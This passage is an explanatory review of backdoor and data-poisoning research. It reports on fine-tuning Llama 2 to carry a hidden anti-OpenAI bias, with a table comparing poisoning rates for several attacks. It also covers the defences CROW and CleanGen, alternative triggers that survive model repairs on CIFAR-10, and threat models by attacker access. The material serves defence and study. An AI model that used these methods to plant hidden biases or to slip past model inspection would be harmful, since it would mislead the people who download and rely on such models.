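Outsiders can poison only the examples they supply, and each one raises the risk of discovery. If an attacker has poisoned 5% of a training set, someone who reads 100 random examples has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. A malicious model builder doesn't face this kind of review and can poison every example.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) points out that most earlier studies assumed the attacker was an outsider and kept the poisoning rate at about 5% or less. Even 5% is high for an attacker who publishes text on the web, since they may supply only a few hundred documents among billions.

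Das and colleagues instead consider a builder who fine-tunes Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to be biased about a topic and then posts it online for others to use. GPT-5 nano scored the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1, and the unmodified model scored 0.13. The table shows attempts to make the model negative about OpenAI:

| Attack | Trigger | 5% poisoned | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
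| Composite backdoor | several chosen words together | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| EmbedX | chosen words | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Virtual prompt injection | the topic | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Plain fine-tuning | the topic | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Preference training | the topic | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Das and colleagues write that every attack except EmbedX generally became more effective at higher poisoning rates, but virtual prompt injection was also an exception. It was already strong at 5%, probably because GPT-4 wrote its training answers, whereas plain fine-tuning used answers from Llama 2 itself. Plain fine-tuning had almost no effect until the whole training set was poisoned. A builder's freedom to poison everything therefore greatly helped this cruder attack but made little difference to virtual prompt injection.

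At 100%, the training set also contains no ordinary examples to keep the model's behaviour normal on other subjects, so the model may have a broader bias instead of a backdoor that only one topic activates. Das and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that does not measure tone.

CROW and CleanGen are two defences that work without the training data. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activity changes smoothly from one layer to the next. In tests, it reduced the bias but left some behind, especially after virtual prompt injection, and it substantially lowered exam scores. CleanGen runs a trusted model next to the suspect one and replaces words to which the suspect model assigns a far higher probability than the trusted model does. It removed more of the bias with little loss of ability, but it doubled the computing needed because both models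 must run.

Das and colleagues describe the poisoning rate's overall effect on both defences as minimal, although a higher rate made virtual prompt injection somewhat harder for CROW to remove. An attacker who poisons all the training data could strengthen a bias without making it much harder to remove.

CleanGen had a considerable advantage in these tests because its trusted model was the same Llama 2 that the attacker had started from. A defender who has the original could often just use that model instead. CleanGen would be more useful when the fine-tuned model can do something the original cannot, but Das and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

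### Other triggers after a repair

Someone who receives a finished model may try to reconstruct the trigger and train the model to ignore it. This may not remove the backdoor, because many different pixel changes can have the same effect inside a network. Suppose a backdoor activates when the combined brightness of two pixels rises by 2. The original trigger brightens the first pixel by 2, but brightening the second by 2, or both by 1, works equally well. If the defender trains the model to ignore only the first pixel, the attacker can still use the second.

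To find such alternatives, Abad and colleagues, in their March 2026 study, took the average difference between the features of triggered and clean images as the backdoor's direction. They then looked for small pixel changes that produced the target label and moved the features the same way, and repeated the search after two repairs. BAN fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to imitate a clean model's internal attention. On CIFAR-10, the success rates were these:

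| Original attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternatives after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternatives after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended pattern | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

These rates are below the 90% or more that Abad and colleagues report as their general finding, but far above the 10% expected by chance.

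They also gave the defender the exact original trigger. Fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels disabled that trigger in most cases, though not the input-aware one. Alternative triggers often still worked, and fine-tuning on those did not help much either. On CIFAR-10, a new search then succeeded at least 95% of the time against models with BadNets, blended or WaNet backdoors.

The practical threat is less clear. The search needs the model's parameters and computes a new pattern for every image. Abad and colleagues confirmed that the original triggers do not work on clean models, but they report no equivalent search for alternative triggers on those models, so it is uncertain how much of the search's success comes from the backdoor.

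The finding helps detection because a method like Neural Cleanse can reveal the backdoor with any pattern that activates it, not just the exact trigger. After a repair, however, a low success rate for the reconstructed trigger does not show that the backdoor is gone. The defender should search again and run the same search on a clean model, if one is available. A victim who has the training data can also remove the poisoned images and train a new model from scratch, as Yang and colleagues did, but a customer with only the finished model cannot.

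### Is full control of training a realistic assumption?

The best argument for studying attackers with full control is that people routinely give strangers this control, by outsourcing training or downloading models from sites such as Hugging Face. Assuming a weaker attacker would understate the risk in these cases.

An attacker who fully controls training also provides a demanding test of defences that inspect a finished model. This attacker can produce any backdoored model that a data poisoner can, by training normally on poisoned data. If an inspection method reliably catches every backdoored model the malicious trainer can produce, it will also catch the poisoner's.

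An attack that succeeds when the attacker controls training may fail when the victim trains the model, and the victim then has defences that are unavailable when the attacker does the training. STRIP caught nearly all of the input-aware trigger's images when the trigger was used as ordinary data poisoning, and SCR caught nearly all of WaNet's. A 99% success rate obtained with full control of training is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to a hospital that trains on its own scans. Calling such a result "worst case" is misleading, because the attacker has more power in the test but the defender has fewer tools.

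Combining full control with an invisible trigger is also odd, because an attacker who runs the training need not show anyone the training images. They could train with a white square and would have to hide it only from people who look at the deployed model's inputs. The model must still pass inspection, but the footprint measurements suggest that a faint trigger does not guarantee that it will.

Results obtained with full control are thus most useful to people who buy or download models, and to designers of inspection methods. They say little about organisations that train their own models, where the first concern is how outsiders could get data or labels into the training set. The table matches each kind of access with the triggers and defences it allows:

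| Access | Plausible attacker | Feasible triggers | Available defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training control | cloud trainer or model builder | any, including generators trained with the classifier | model inspection and repair, input screening, repeated training if the client supplied the data |
| Data-only | data contributor or web publisher | patches, warps, hidden strings, rare phrases, patterns made with a surrogate | data filtering, robust training, model inspection and repair, input screening |
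| Label-only | paid annotator | features already in the images, or a pattern added after training | label checks, robust training, model inspection and repair, input screening |
| Weight access | someone who reposts a model, or an insider | patterns matched to the edited neurons | comparison with the original weights, model inspection and repair, input screening |
| Query-only | any user | none planted, only inputs that exploit existing weaknesses | query limits, withheld confidence scores, input screening |
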